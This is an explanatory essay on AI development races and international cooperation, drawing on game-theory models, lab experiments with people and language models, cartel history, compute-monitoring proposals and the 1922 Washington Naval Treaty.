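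Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that the danger can rise when teams know more about one another. In their model, two teams with an enmity of 1 run a 50% risk of disaster when neither knows any team's capability, including its own, and a 67% risk when each knows both teams' capabilities. With an enmity of 0.5, the risk is zero without this information and 42% with it. A team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut in safety would win the race, and the leader knows this too, whereas a team without the information can't tell whether a cut would change the result. The effect is weaker with more teams. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is 80% without the information and 83% with it.

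AI companies can see from public leaderboards roughly where they stand, which is a reason to be careful about what an agreement has its members disclose. Disclosing a dangerous fault helps everyone avoid it, but if the leader learns that a rival is a month from catching up, it may skip a test.

These results depend on the race having a single finish line. At the AI frontier, the lead has changed every few months, and second place has been quite profitable. The model fits better if one developer might gain a lasting advantage, for example by using AI to speed up its own research until nobody could catch it.

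The danger in the model comes from the gap between winning and losing, so one remedy is to narrow it. Bova and colleagues examine the Windfall Clause, under which companies promise in advance to give away a large share of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. Suppose that two companies with an enmity of 1 each promise half the prize, and that they regard the whole prize going to the chosen causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. In the model, the promise lowers their enmity to 0.625 and the risk of disaster from 67% to 49%. Each company's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.28, even though the winner gives away half its prize, because a disaster is less likely to leave them with no prize at all.

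Bova and colleagues studied a windfall clause, in which AI companies promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits. They found that companies gain by signing in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race is more dangerous. The promise would take effect only once every competitor had signed. Its weakness is that a company with such large profits might be powerful enough to break it.

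*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a second race model in which having fewer teams helps. The race lasts many rounds, and teams tend to copy whichever strategy is doing best. Teams that skip safety precautions move faster and save money, but risk a setback in which they lose everything. Suppose unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is much larger than what teams earn along the way. The teams are then better off if all of them are safe whenever the risk of a setback is above 33%, but safe behaviour prevails only when the risk is above 78% with two teams, or 94% with five. When the risk is between 33% and the higher threshold, the teams end up skipping precautions, which leaves all of them worse off. This range widens as more teams join.

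A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which will beat all the safe ones. Safe teams do better when the race is long, because their steady earnings then count for more than the prize. Han and colleagues count only the racers' own payoffs, so the 33% threshold is probably too high for anyone who also cares about the public.

### What people and language models did in experimental races

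Both models assume that the racers calculate, or at least copy those who do well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave, using participants recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending. The player who was further ahead then won 100 units, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. That risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90% for a winner who had always chosen it.

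| Maximum risk | Average payoff to each if both are always Safe | Average payoff to each if both are always Unsafe | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56.4% |

At the two higher levels of risk, a pair that always chose Safe would have done far better than a pair that always chose Unsafe, yet people chose Unsafe more than half the time. They had reason to be afraid of choosing Safe, since a player who always did so against a rival who always chose Unsafe had an expected payoff of only about 5. They were also tempted to choose Unsafe, since doing so just once was enough to win the whole prize against a rival who always chose Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that single choice carried less than a 7% risk of a setback.

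Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that participants' willingness to gamble would help explain their choices. Neither prediction was confirmed. Participants chose Unsafe somewhat more often at 10%, a level the researchers added later, but at that level two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones.

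The most interesting findings come from unplanned analyses. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if their rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly in the opposite direction.

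The experiment can't show whether having few players helps cooperation, because everyone played in pairs. Setbacks also hurt only the player who had them, so a careless winner harmed nobody else.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models and extended it to groups of up to five. In races between two players, the share of Unsafe choices over the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33% and people at 56%. In the larger groups, they tested two small OpenAI models:

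| Players in the race | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

The share of Unsafe choices was highest with four players for both models, so it neither rose nor fell steadily with group size. It depended far more on which model was playing. Pham and colleagues warn against attributing even these small differences to group size. Adding a player also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

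Being behind had no consistent effect either. With neutral instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When the instructions described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Part of the reason may be that Unsafe choices put a player in the lead, so the leaders had often already been taking risks.

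The models also may not have understood the game well. Pham and colleagues quizzed a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. In all seven models they tested with a full range of executive descriptions, changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by at least 50 percentage points. Because a line of instructions can change these rates so much, they are a poor guide to what an AI company would do.

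These experiments support the idea that one player's carelessness makes others careless, but they don't test the predictions about the number of actors. A fair test would put people in groups of two, three and six, and keep each player's payoffs comparable across group sizes.

### When a shared catastrophe outweighs rivalry

The usual reply is that an AI catastrophe would be a loss for every actor, including the winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a race between the United States and China: a country might lose the race, the race might start a war, or humanity might lose control of AI systems far more intelligent than people. An uncontrollable system would be as bad for the country that built it as for its rival, so the paper concludes that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a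 race.

But a shared danger doesn't always change what the actors do. Han and colleagues tried a version of their model in which a setback to an unsafe team also destroyed the payoffs of its safe rivals. When the prize was close, this made almost no difference, because a safe team that loses the race gets very little anyway and so has little to lose from a disaster.

A calculation shows when the shared danger is enough to keep a developer out of a race. Suppose each developer in the race adds its own independent risk of a catastrophe that would leave everyone with nothing, and all are equally likely to win. As in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, the winner gets 1 and everyone else gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. Joining improves a developer's chance of winning but makes a catastrophe more likely. The table gives the level of enmity above which a developer joins.

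| Racers, including the newcomer | Newcomer adds a 10% risk | Newcomer adds a 30% risk | Newcomer adds a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

With one rival already racing and an added risk of 10%, a developer joins if it regards the rival's victory as more than 18% as bad as a catastrophe. With nine rivals already racing, it joins only if that figure is above 53%, because it would have just one chance in ten of winning. Here a small number of actors makes things worse, since each has a good chance of the prize. (Against that, a larger field is more likely to include a reckless developer.)

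The only risk that affects a developer's decision whether to join the race is the risk it would add itself, because the risk other racers have already created reduces the value of joining and of staying out in the same proportion. Telling a company that the race as a whole is terribly dangerous may therefore have less effect than showing it how much danger it would add.

If enmity is 1, only certain catastrophe would keep a developer out of the race. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously, quoting a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival, much as some people said "better dead than Red" during the Cold War.

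Some people treat the shared danger as a reason to race. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build a healthy lead and give up part of it for safety during the most dangerous stage. The model by Armstrong and his co-authors gives this some support, since a leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe and still win. But in that model the lead comes from luck, and a country that tries to build one gives its rival a reason to hurry. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China would stand by while the United States built superintelligence, or that the current American government would make safety a priority.

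The actors also disagree about how large the danger is. In the two-racer case, a developer that thinks joining would add a 30% risk joins only if its enmity is above 0.46. If it thinks the added risk is 1%, the threshold falls to 0.02, which almost any competitor would exceed. Two developers with the same enmity toward each other could therefore make opposite choices, and evidence that convinced the more optimistic one of the danger might do more for an agreement than any improvement in their relations.

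Rendall and colleagues suggest that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other kinds of cooperation fail, because it makes the winner more likely to know how to control its system. But making the race safer also makes it more attractive. Suppose that research cuts the risk each racer adds from 30% to 10%. A developer with an enmity of 0.3, which would have left its one rival to race alone, now joins in. Even so, the two together create a 19% risk of catastrophe, less than the 30% the rival created alone.

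## Test whether the parties can see and answer a breach

Even bitter rivals may keep an agreement if they would lose more than they gained by breaking it. That depends on how soon the others would notice a breach and what they could do about it.

Breaches should be easier to see and answer when there are few actors. If each company has five large data centres, an inspector has ten sites to visit when there are two companies and a hundred when there are twenty. Cheats are also easier to identify. Suppose the members of an agreement know only the total computing power they have used for training, and that total is over the limit. If there are two members, the honest one can subtract its own figure to find the other's, but if there are six, an honest member knows only that at least one of the other five has cheated. When there are just two, either can also answer a breach without hurting anyone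 but the cheat, which was one of Oye's reasons for expecting small groups to cooperate.

### How much the future has to matter

Economists have studied this problem mostly in cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. A cartel harms its customers and an AI safety agreement ought to benefit outsiders, but both depend on members resisting the temptation to cheat.

*Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) considers n firms that sell the same product to customers who always buy from the cheapest. If every firm charges the same high price, each earns Π/n per round, where Π is the profit from the whole market. A firm that charges slightly less takes almost all of Π for one round, but the others then cut their prices until no firm makes a profit.

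Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm puts on the next round's payoff compared with this round's. An impatient firm has a low δ, and so does one that thinks the game may soon end. An honest firm's profits are worth Π/n + δΠ/n + δ²Π/n and so on, which adds up to Π/(n(1 − δ)). Cheating brings Π. Honesty is therefore at least as good when

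δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

So δ must be at least 0.5 with two firms, 0.75 with four and 0.9 with ten. If the only reason to discount the future is that the game might end, two firms can keep a deal when each round has up to a 50% chance of being the last, but for ten firms the limit is 10%.

The number of firms matters here because they divide a fixed profit, so each new member shrinks what a firm earns by keeping to the agreement but not what it would gain by cheating. That reasoning would fit an agreement among AI developers to share out customers, but not an agreement to avoid a catastrophe, because extra members don't dilute the benefit of avoiding one. Having few actors helps that second kind of agreement mainly by making breaches easier to notice and answer.

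### When the others are slow to notice

Suppose each developer gets 3 a round if they all hold back and 1 if they all race, while one that races alone gets 5. Their discount factor is 0.9. Keeping the deal forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. If a developer breaks the deal and the others respond by racing from the next round on, it gets 5 and then 1 in every later round. That is worth 5 + 9 = 14, less than half the value of keeping the deal.

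If the others take L rounds to respond, the breach is worth 50 − 40 × 0.9^L. With a delay of six rounds, that is 28.7, so restraint is still worth more, but with seven it is 30.9 and the deal fails. With these payoffs and any discount factor, restraint holds if a payoff L rounds away counts for at least half as much as one today.

Suppose a round in this rule is a month, and a developer discounts the future only because somebody might win the race outright. If it thinks the chance of this is 10% each month, the deal can survive a delay of six months. If it thinks the chance is 3%, the deal can survive 22 months. A company that expects a decisive breakthrough soon is therefore much harder to hold to an agreement and would need much closer watching.

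The response to a breach can be temporary. A cheat gains an extra 2 from a one-round breach and loses 2, compared with restraint, in each round of racing that follows. After discounting, the loss from one round of racing is 1.8, slightly too little to deter the breach, but the loss from two is 3.4. A short suspension is also safer if members can make mistakes. Suppose that each honest member has a 1% chance per round of looking like a cheat, and that one false alarm ends the deal for good. Keeping the deal is then worth about 27 with two members, 23 with six and 18 with twenty. With sixty it is worth 13.9, less than the 14 from cheating, so false alarms alone make the deal fail.

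A bigger problem is a breach that might win the whole race. Suppose a developer racing alone also has a probability q of winning a prize worth 100, and that winning ends the game. If the others respond after one round, the breach is worth 5 + 100q + 9(1 − q), or 14 + 91q, which is more than 30 once q passes about 0.18. Each extra round of delay gives the cheat another chance at the prize.

| Rounds before the others respond | Highest chance of winning, per round, at which restraint survives |
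|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 2 | 7.6% |
| 3 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 0.3% |

The deal could survive a delay of six rounds if there were no prize, but a chance of about one in 300 of winning the prize each round is enough to break it. The threat of later punishment does little to deter a developer that expects to have won by then.

### What happens in experimental markets

In laboratory markets, two firms often learn to cooperate without communicating, but four rarely do. In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) ran markets in which two to five firms chose how much to produce. Pairs sometimes colluded by producing less. Groups of three tended to produce as much as theory predicts for firms that each pursue their own profit, and groups of four or five never colluded.

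More time doesn't seem to help the larger groups collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran similar markets for 1,200 rounds. Pairs slowly became more collusive, but no group of four became permanently so. According to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, later studies have mostly found the same advantage for small groups. But one comparison of two firms with three found no statistically significant difference when the players were managers. AI companies are also run by managers rather than undergraduates, so this is a reason for some caution in applying the results to them.

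Players in most of these experiments couldn't talk. To find out how much that matters, Fonseca and Normann had 168 students play a pricing game in groups of different sizes. The player with the lowest price won all the customers, who would pay up to 100. In the main version, players spent 29 rounds in silence and then 24 in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting their prices. Their promises weren't binding.

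| Firms | Discount factor needed in theory | Average selling price, no talking | Average selling price, talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Prices fell as the number of firms rose, whether or not the firms could talk. But talking made more difference than the number of firms, and eight firms that could talk did slightly better than two that couldn't. The eight also did better than standard theory allows, because from the twentieth round of each phase on, the game had only a 5/6 chance of continuing after each round, which is too low for eight firms to sustain a deal. The theory also gives no reason for talking to matter, since talking doesn't change the reward for cheating.

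Talking raised prices by 75 points in groups of four, compared with 43 in pairs and 54 in groups of eight. Pairs already cooperated fairly well without talking, while larger groups struggled to cooperate even when they could talk. If the AI frontier has about half a dozen serious developers, it may be close to the size at which open discussion helps most. But only six groups of each size took part, and that size could easily differ outside this game.

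Larger groups also recovered less often. When the selling price had dropped below 99, it returned to 99 or 100 in the next round 19% of the time with two firms, 12% with four, 13% with six and 5% with eight. Recovery may matter as much as preventing the first breach, because an agreement that lasts for years will probably have to survive a few breaches.

Players who can talk can also persuade one another not to punish a cheat, which in theory makes the threat of punishment less credible. Fonseca and Normann point out that experiments have shown little sign of this problem, and that in one, players made more price agreements when they could renegotiate.

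The benefits of talking also lasted after it stopped. Six groups of four could talk in the first phase but not in the second, and their prices averaged 67 in the second phase, compared with 6 for groups that had not yet talked. Practice doesn't explain the difference, since groups that played both phases in silence averaged about 6 in the second. Prices drifted down once the talking stopped, so the effect might have faded in a longer game. Still, a period of regular contact between AI developers could make their later restraint more durable, even if the contact were interrupted.

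### What held real cartels together

Evidence from real cartels gives less support to the idea that having few members helps. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed a large body of research and found no simple relationship between the number of firms and a cartel's success. The typical cartel lasted five or six years, although many collapsed within a year. In a sample of American cases that the legal scholar Richard Posner collected, 52% of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of larger ones.

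That difference could easily be chance, since there were only 28 cartels in the larger category. The records may also hide an advantage of small numbers. Researchers mostly know about cartels that prosecutors caught, and large ones may be easier to catch. Two or three firms may not need a formal cartel if each can watch what the others charge, so they would be missing from the records. The experiment by Fonseca and Normann supports this last explanation, because pairs had the least to gain from talking.

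In many recent international cartels with more than about half a dozen firms, an industry association or even a government also played an important part in running the cartel. Large groups can evidently keep an agreement if somebody collects the figures and deals with disputes, though small groups can sometimes manage without that help.

Levenstein and Suslow doubt that secret cheating is the main reason cartels fail. In the case studies they reviewed, it ended fewer than 10% of cartel episodes. New competitors ended just over a third, and disagreements over terms about a quarter. In broader statistical studies, cheating and disagreements together ended between 24% and 59% of episodes, but those figures don't separate cheating from open quarrels over a firm's share. The two are easier to tell apart in the case studies, though these probably include too many successful cartels.

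Cheating may have been rare because cartels worked hard to expose it. Seven of the 19 industries in the case studies had a joint sales agency, which sold everyone's output and left members little chance to undercut one another. American sugar refiners met every week, and their association acted as a court where accused firms could respond. Some European cartels sent their figures to a Swiss company, Fides, which combined them and gave members only the totals. AI developers might want something similar, because in the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, knowing exactly how close rivals are can make a race more dangerous. But if there are only two members, each can work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total.

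Successful cartels also tended to answer breaches with compensation instead of a price war. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, members compared sales at the end of each year, and a firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy from one that had sold less. Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that cartels with a plan for handling variations in demand were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Retaliation may not have caused the breakups, since a cartel already in trouble has more cheating to punish. Still, the finding suggests that a developer that exceeded a limit on computing power should have a way to make up for it, for example by using less in the next quarter, before anyone threatens to restart the race.

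The possibility of retaliation still matters. Before the First World War, the American firm Dow Chemical agreed to leave certain markets for bromine products to a German cartel. When the war stopped the Germans from exporting, and so from punishing a breach, Dow began selling in those markets.

The 2011 study also found that changes in individual firms' discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, while market interest rates did not. A firm with a high discount rate, and so a low discount factor, gives less weight to the future. An AI agreement may therefore depend on its least patient member. A developer that is about to run out of money, or thinks it is about to win, could break a deal that suits all the others.

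Large, infrequent decisions are especially hard to police. In an American electrical equipment cartel of the 1950s, firms could take turns winning switchgear contracts because orders were small and frequent. A single order for turbine generators could be worth a year's sales, so no such formula worked and the firms had to keep in regular contact. Training a frontier AI model is more like selling a turbine generator. Belfield observed in 2024 that the few companies able to carry out the largest training runs did so only once or twice a year. An agreement would therefore be tested rarely, and a company would gain more from each breach.

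### When larger groups contribute as much

Another kind of experiment seems to contradict the idea that small groups cooperate better. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, put people in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. In each of ten rounds, everyone received 50 tokens and decided how many to keep and how many to put in a common account. Each token kept earned its owner one cent, while each token in the common account earned every member of the group, including the giver, either 0.30 or 0.75 cents. Each person therefore earned more by keeping everything, although the group earned the most if everyone gave everything.

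Groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10 when the return was 0.30, but group size made no clear difference when it was 0.75. Most participants played for extra course credit over several days, but three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single session gave even more.

The result is less surprising given k, the size of the smallest group that gains by acting without the rest. With a return of 0.30, four people who each give a token get back 1.2 cents apiece, so k is 4 whatever the size of the group. Four willing members are therefore enough in a group of 100, but they are the entire membership of a group of four. The larger groups also had much more to gain from full cooperation. Each person stood to gain $14.50 per round in a group of 100, compared with 10 cents in a group of four.

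A harder test is one in which each person's contribution makes almost no difference to anyone. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, ran such a test with groups of 60 and 100 by linking laboratories at four German universities. When the return was 0.02, it took 50 contributors to break even. People still gave an average of 11% of their money in groups of 60 and 13% in groups of 100. When the return was 0.04, they gave 20% and 23%. Groups of eight with a return of 0.25 gave 27%.

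Olson had expected groups like the larger ones to provide little or nothing, so these results count against his prediction. But by the tenth round, contributions had fallen to between 3% and 8% in the large groups and to 13% in the groups of eight. One likely reason is that many people are willing to give if others do, but cut back when they find others giving less.

Small groups in both experiments lacked the advantages that matter most here, because participants saw only group totals or averages and couldn't punish anyone in particular. Two or three AI developers, by contrast, may know exactly which of them has broken a promise. The experiments show that people in small groups are not naturally more generous, but they didn't test whether a large group can police an agreement as well as a small one.

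### What outsiders can see at the AI frontier

The supply of advanced chips is probably the easiest thing to track, because so few companies make them. Belfield proposes to register every chip under a unique identity, record each change of owner, and carry out random audits. Smuggling would be the main weakness, since China has a large stock of smuggled chips.

Large data centres are also difficult to hide. They take many months to build, show up in satellite images and need enormous amounts of electricity. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. But a building's size and power supply show only how much computing its owner could do, not whether the owner is training a new model or answering customers' questions, since the same chips can do both.

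To tell the difference, somebody has to check how the chips are being used. Belfield suggests that the owners of the largest data centres should send auditors anonymised usage reports, which inspectors could later compare with what they find on site. Auditors could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. If 2% of the chips in a registry were secretly in use and could not answer, 100 random challenges would have an 87% chance of finding at least one, and 200 a 98% chance. These figures are the same for a thousand chips as for a million, so the method would work in very large data centres. It would not find chips that were never in the registry, and some chips in legitimate use would fail to answer because of faults.

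Many developers rent their computing power, which makes a breach easier to detect. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer is using and for how long, so it could confirm or contradict the customer's own report. A company such as Google, which trains models in its own data centres, has no outside provider that could do this.

A developer can make a training run less conspicuous by using fewer chips for longer. Belfield discusses a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, the figure used in a 2023 American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so 100,000 of them would reach the threshold in about a month. That many chips would need well over 100 megawatts. With 10,000 chips, the run would take nearly ten months but need only a tenth of the power. If a better algorithm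 cut the necessary calculations by two-thirds, the smaller cluster could finish in just over three months without crossing the threshold.

Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or advances in training a model across many sites, would weaken the case for controlling AI through computing power. Such control is also harder because developers now put much of their computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Much of this work is generating answers, so it can look very similar to ordinary use.

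Algorithms are even harder to monitor. Researchers can test an idea on a small model, and the result may fit in a few pages of notes. A developer could therefore obey a limit on large training runs and still improve its models. Detecting this would require inspecting its research, which is what it most wants to keep from competitors.

Internal use of unreleased models may be the hardest breach to detect. A company can use a finished model for its own research for months without telling anyone, and from outside this looks like any other use of its chips. Rivals might notice only when the company's next release is surprisingly good. By the arithmetic of the earlier example, that could be too late, because the company would already have had several months of extra progress and several chances of a decisive lead.

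Limits on releases are therefore the easiest to check, but they do least to slow development. Limits on the largest training runs are harder to check but still feasible, at least where inspectors can reach the data centres. Checking a promise not to use a powerful model internally would depend mostly on access to the company's own records and staff. The small number of frontier companies helps somewhat, because their researchers often know one another and move between them, so a secret may get out. But a developer could probably keep a secret if it only needed to do so for six months.

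## Find who can block the agreement and what blocking is worth

Fewer parties make a negotiation quicker and cheaper. Four parties can talk in six different pairs, while twenty have 190.

The drawback of a small group is that it can seldom manage without one of its members. An actor is pivotal if the agreement would fail or lose most of its value without it. A pivotal actor can become a holdout, withholding its consent to get better terms.

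### An agreement among four, with and without a veto

Suppose four developers are considering an agreement that would bring each a benefit of 5 and a loss of 2. Each would have a net gain of 3, so the agreement is worth 12 to the four together.

If the agreement needs all four actors, any one of them can destroy the entire gain of 12 by refusing. Under an equal split, the other three would gain 9 between them, and they would do better to give up almost all of it than to lose the agreement. A successful holdout could therefore end up with nearly 12. All four can reason this way, so their claims add up to nearly 48. An equal split would leave everyone better off than no agreement, but each actor would like to be the last to settle.

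Now suppose that any three developers are enough, that the benefit still reaches all four, and that only members pay. Nobody has a veto, because if one developer demands a special payment, the others can go ahead without it. But the one left out gets 5 while the members get 3, so each would rather be left out, and if two stay out, the agreement fails. If the four decide separately, and each is just uncertain enough about the others to be indifferent between joining and staying out, each joins with a probability of 82% and the agreement fails about 15% of the time.

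The rule for when an agreement takes effect therefore involves a tradeoff between preventing holdouts and preventing free riding. Requiring every party to sign first, as the Windfall Clause does, makes free riding impossible but gives each party a veto.

A larger group can keep any single party from blocking an agreement while letting only a small share of its members free-ride. An agreement among twenty parties could take effect with eighteen signatures, so no single party could block it and at most two could free-ride. With four parties, requiring three signatures instead of four lets a quarter of the group free-ride. An agreement between two parties, such as the United States and China, needs both, so each always has a veto.

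### Why caring about the future can delay an agreement

How long the parties hold out depends partly on how long they expect the terms to last. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that states must first settle on one of many possible agreements and then keep one another from breaking it. A discount factor close to 1 makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it also gives states more reason to hold out for better terms, because whoever gets them will enjoy them for longer.

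In Fearon's model, two states choose between two agreements. Both prefer either agreement to none, but each favours a different one. They wait until one gives in, and neither gains anything in the meantime.

Suppose two states prefer different agreements, and each values its favourite at 6 a year and the other at 5. With a discount factor of 0.90 a year, the extra 1 a year is worth about 10 in total. Holding out for a year means losing 5, so it is worthwhile if the other side has roughly an even chance of giving in during that year. With a discount factor of 0.98, the extra 1 a year is worth about 50, so a one-in-ten chance is enough.

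Now suppose that a state can also cheat once the agreement is in force. It gets 55 a year until the other side notices, after which the agreement collapses and both get nothing. Fearon's formulas then give these results:

| Discount factor, per year | Average wait for an agreement | Longest delay in noticing a breach that the agreement can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 2.4 months | 2.3 months |
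| 0.90 | 1 year | 11 months |
| 0.98 | 5 years | 4 years 9 months |

The most patient states can keep an agreement even if inspectors take years to catch a cheat, but they may also take years to sign it. Those waits before signing are the longest averages the model allows, and one side may also give in at once.

The model's main weakness is that it allows only two agreements. Standard bargaining theory predicts that the states would settle immediately if they could propose anything in between and each knew how much the other needed a deal. In practice they seldom know this, and a state may hold out to show that it can do without a deal. Fearon concedes that it is theoretically unclear whether patience prolongs the talks in that case.

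Fearon also relies on cases, because a government's discount factor is hard to measure. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions only in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority ran out. In the 1950s, American officials said they could not accept arms control without inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. But in June 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American arms production indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to hold out for better terms.

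He also warns that studying negotiations can make enforcement look less important than it is, because states rarely bargain seriously over a deal they don't expect to hold. Hard bargaining over limits on AI might therefore be an encouraging sign that the parties expect the limits to hold.

A pacing agreement would have to settle what each developer may train and from what starting point. Those terms matter only briefly if a lead lasts a few months, but they may decide who wins if the parties think that whoever is ahead at some critical moment will stay ahead. Suppose the worse terms are worth 5 a year and the discount factor is 0.90. If the value of the better terms rises from 6 a year to 10, the average wait for an agreement rises from one year to five. The prospect of a lasting lead also makes an agreement harder to keep, because it makes a breach more tempting.

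An actor that expects to be ahead next year has another reason to wait, because it could then demand better terms. When the lead changes every few months, several developers may each expect to be ahead.

A temporary agreement might make developers less likely to hold out. In Fearon's model, states settle sooner when there is less time left to benefit from cooperation. Developers might accept unfavourable limits for a year that they would never accept permanently. But they could hold out again at every renewal, and they would have less to lose by cheating near the end of each term.

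### What five naval powers agreed in 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a good historical test, because a few rivals agreed to limit an expensive technology that each considered vital to its security. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy had most of the world's modern battleships. The treaty capped each country's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The five also scrapped many ships and agreed to pause building new ones.

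The countries bargained mostly over their shares of tonnage. The U.S. Naval Institute records that Britain and Japan welcomed the pause but resisted the American proposal for a 5:5:3 tonnage ratio. Japan also wanted to keep the Mutsu, a new battleship the Americans had proposed to scrap. It succeeded, but in return the United States finished two battleships it had offered to scrap, and Britain built two new ones.

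Japanese planners wanted 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%, a difference of 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest size the treaty allowed. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, accepted 60% over the protests of his own officers. In return, according to 1914-1918-online, he got a ban on further fortification of certain Pacific islands, which would leave the American fleet with weaker bases near Japan. By bargaining over ships and bases together, the two countries reached a compromise they might not have reached by arguing about the ratio alone.

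Japan was also in a weaker bargaining position. Katō told his officers that the country needed sound finances and good relations with the United States. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that he saw an advantage in limits that would shrink the American fleet too. The United States was much richer and could have outbuilt Japan, so it had less to lose if the talks failed. In Fearon's model, the side that loses less without an agreement can hold out longer and usually gets the terms it prefers.

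The Americans also knew that Japan would settle for 60% if it had to, because their codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegates. A Japanese threat to walk out would therefore have been worth little. CIMSEC, a naval affairs organisation, describes a second source of American intelligence, staff in Tokyo who telegraphed more than a thousand pages of reports a month.

France used its veto to narrow the treaty. It accepted its share of capital ships on condition that the limits did not cover smaller warships and submarines. The five powers capped the smaller ships at 10,000 tons and their guns at 8 inches, but Costlow notes that they did not limit the number of ships.

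The naval powers soon began competing to build cruisers of about that size. The United States, Britain and Japan failed to agree on limits for them at Geneva in 1927. They succeeded in London in 1930, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. A limit on the largest AI training runs could similarly push developers to compete on better algorithms.

In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Under its terms, one country's withdrawal ended the treaty for all, so it lapsed at the end of 1936. By then Japan had seized Manchuria, and the officers who had always opposed the 60% ratio had won the argument inside the navy.

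The small number of powers helps explain why the treaty was possible. Negotiators produced it in only about three months. No outsider had enough battleships to take advantage of the members' restraint. Battleships also took years to build and were hard to hide.

But small numbers can't explain why the arrangement later broke down, because the same five powers were in it throughout. How much each wanted an agreement did change. In 1922 governments were short of money after the First World War, and they settled several disputes over China and the Pacific at the same conference. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), an American document, says the plan was to improve relations in the Far East so that war would seem less likely and the powers could limit their fleets. By 1934 Japan's government no longer thought the terms were worth keeping.

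### What each supplier of chipmaking equipment can refuse

Some of the states that could block an AI agreement are not frontier actors. Belfield notes that many steps of the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, and that these are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Netherlands has no company at the AI frontier, but it can decide which countries get these machines.

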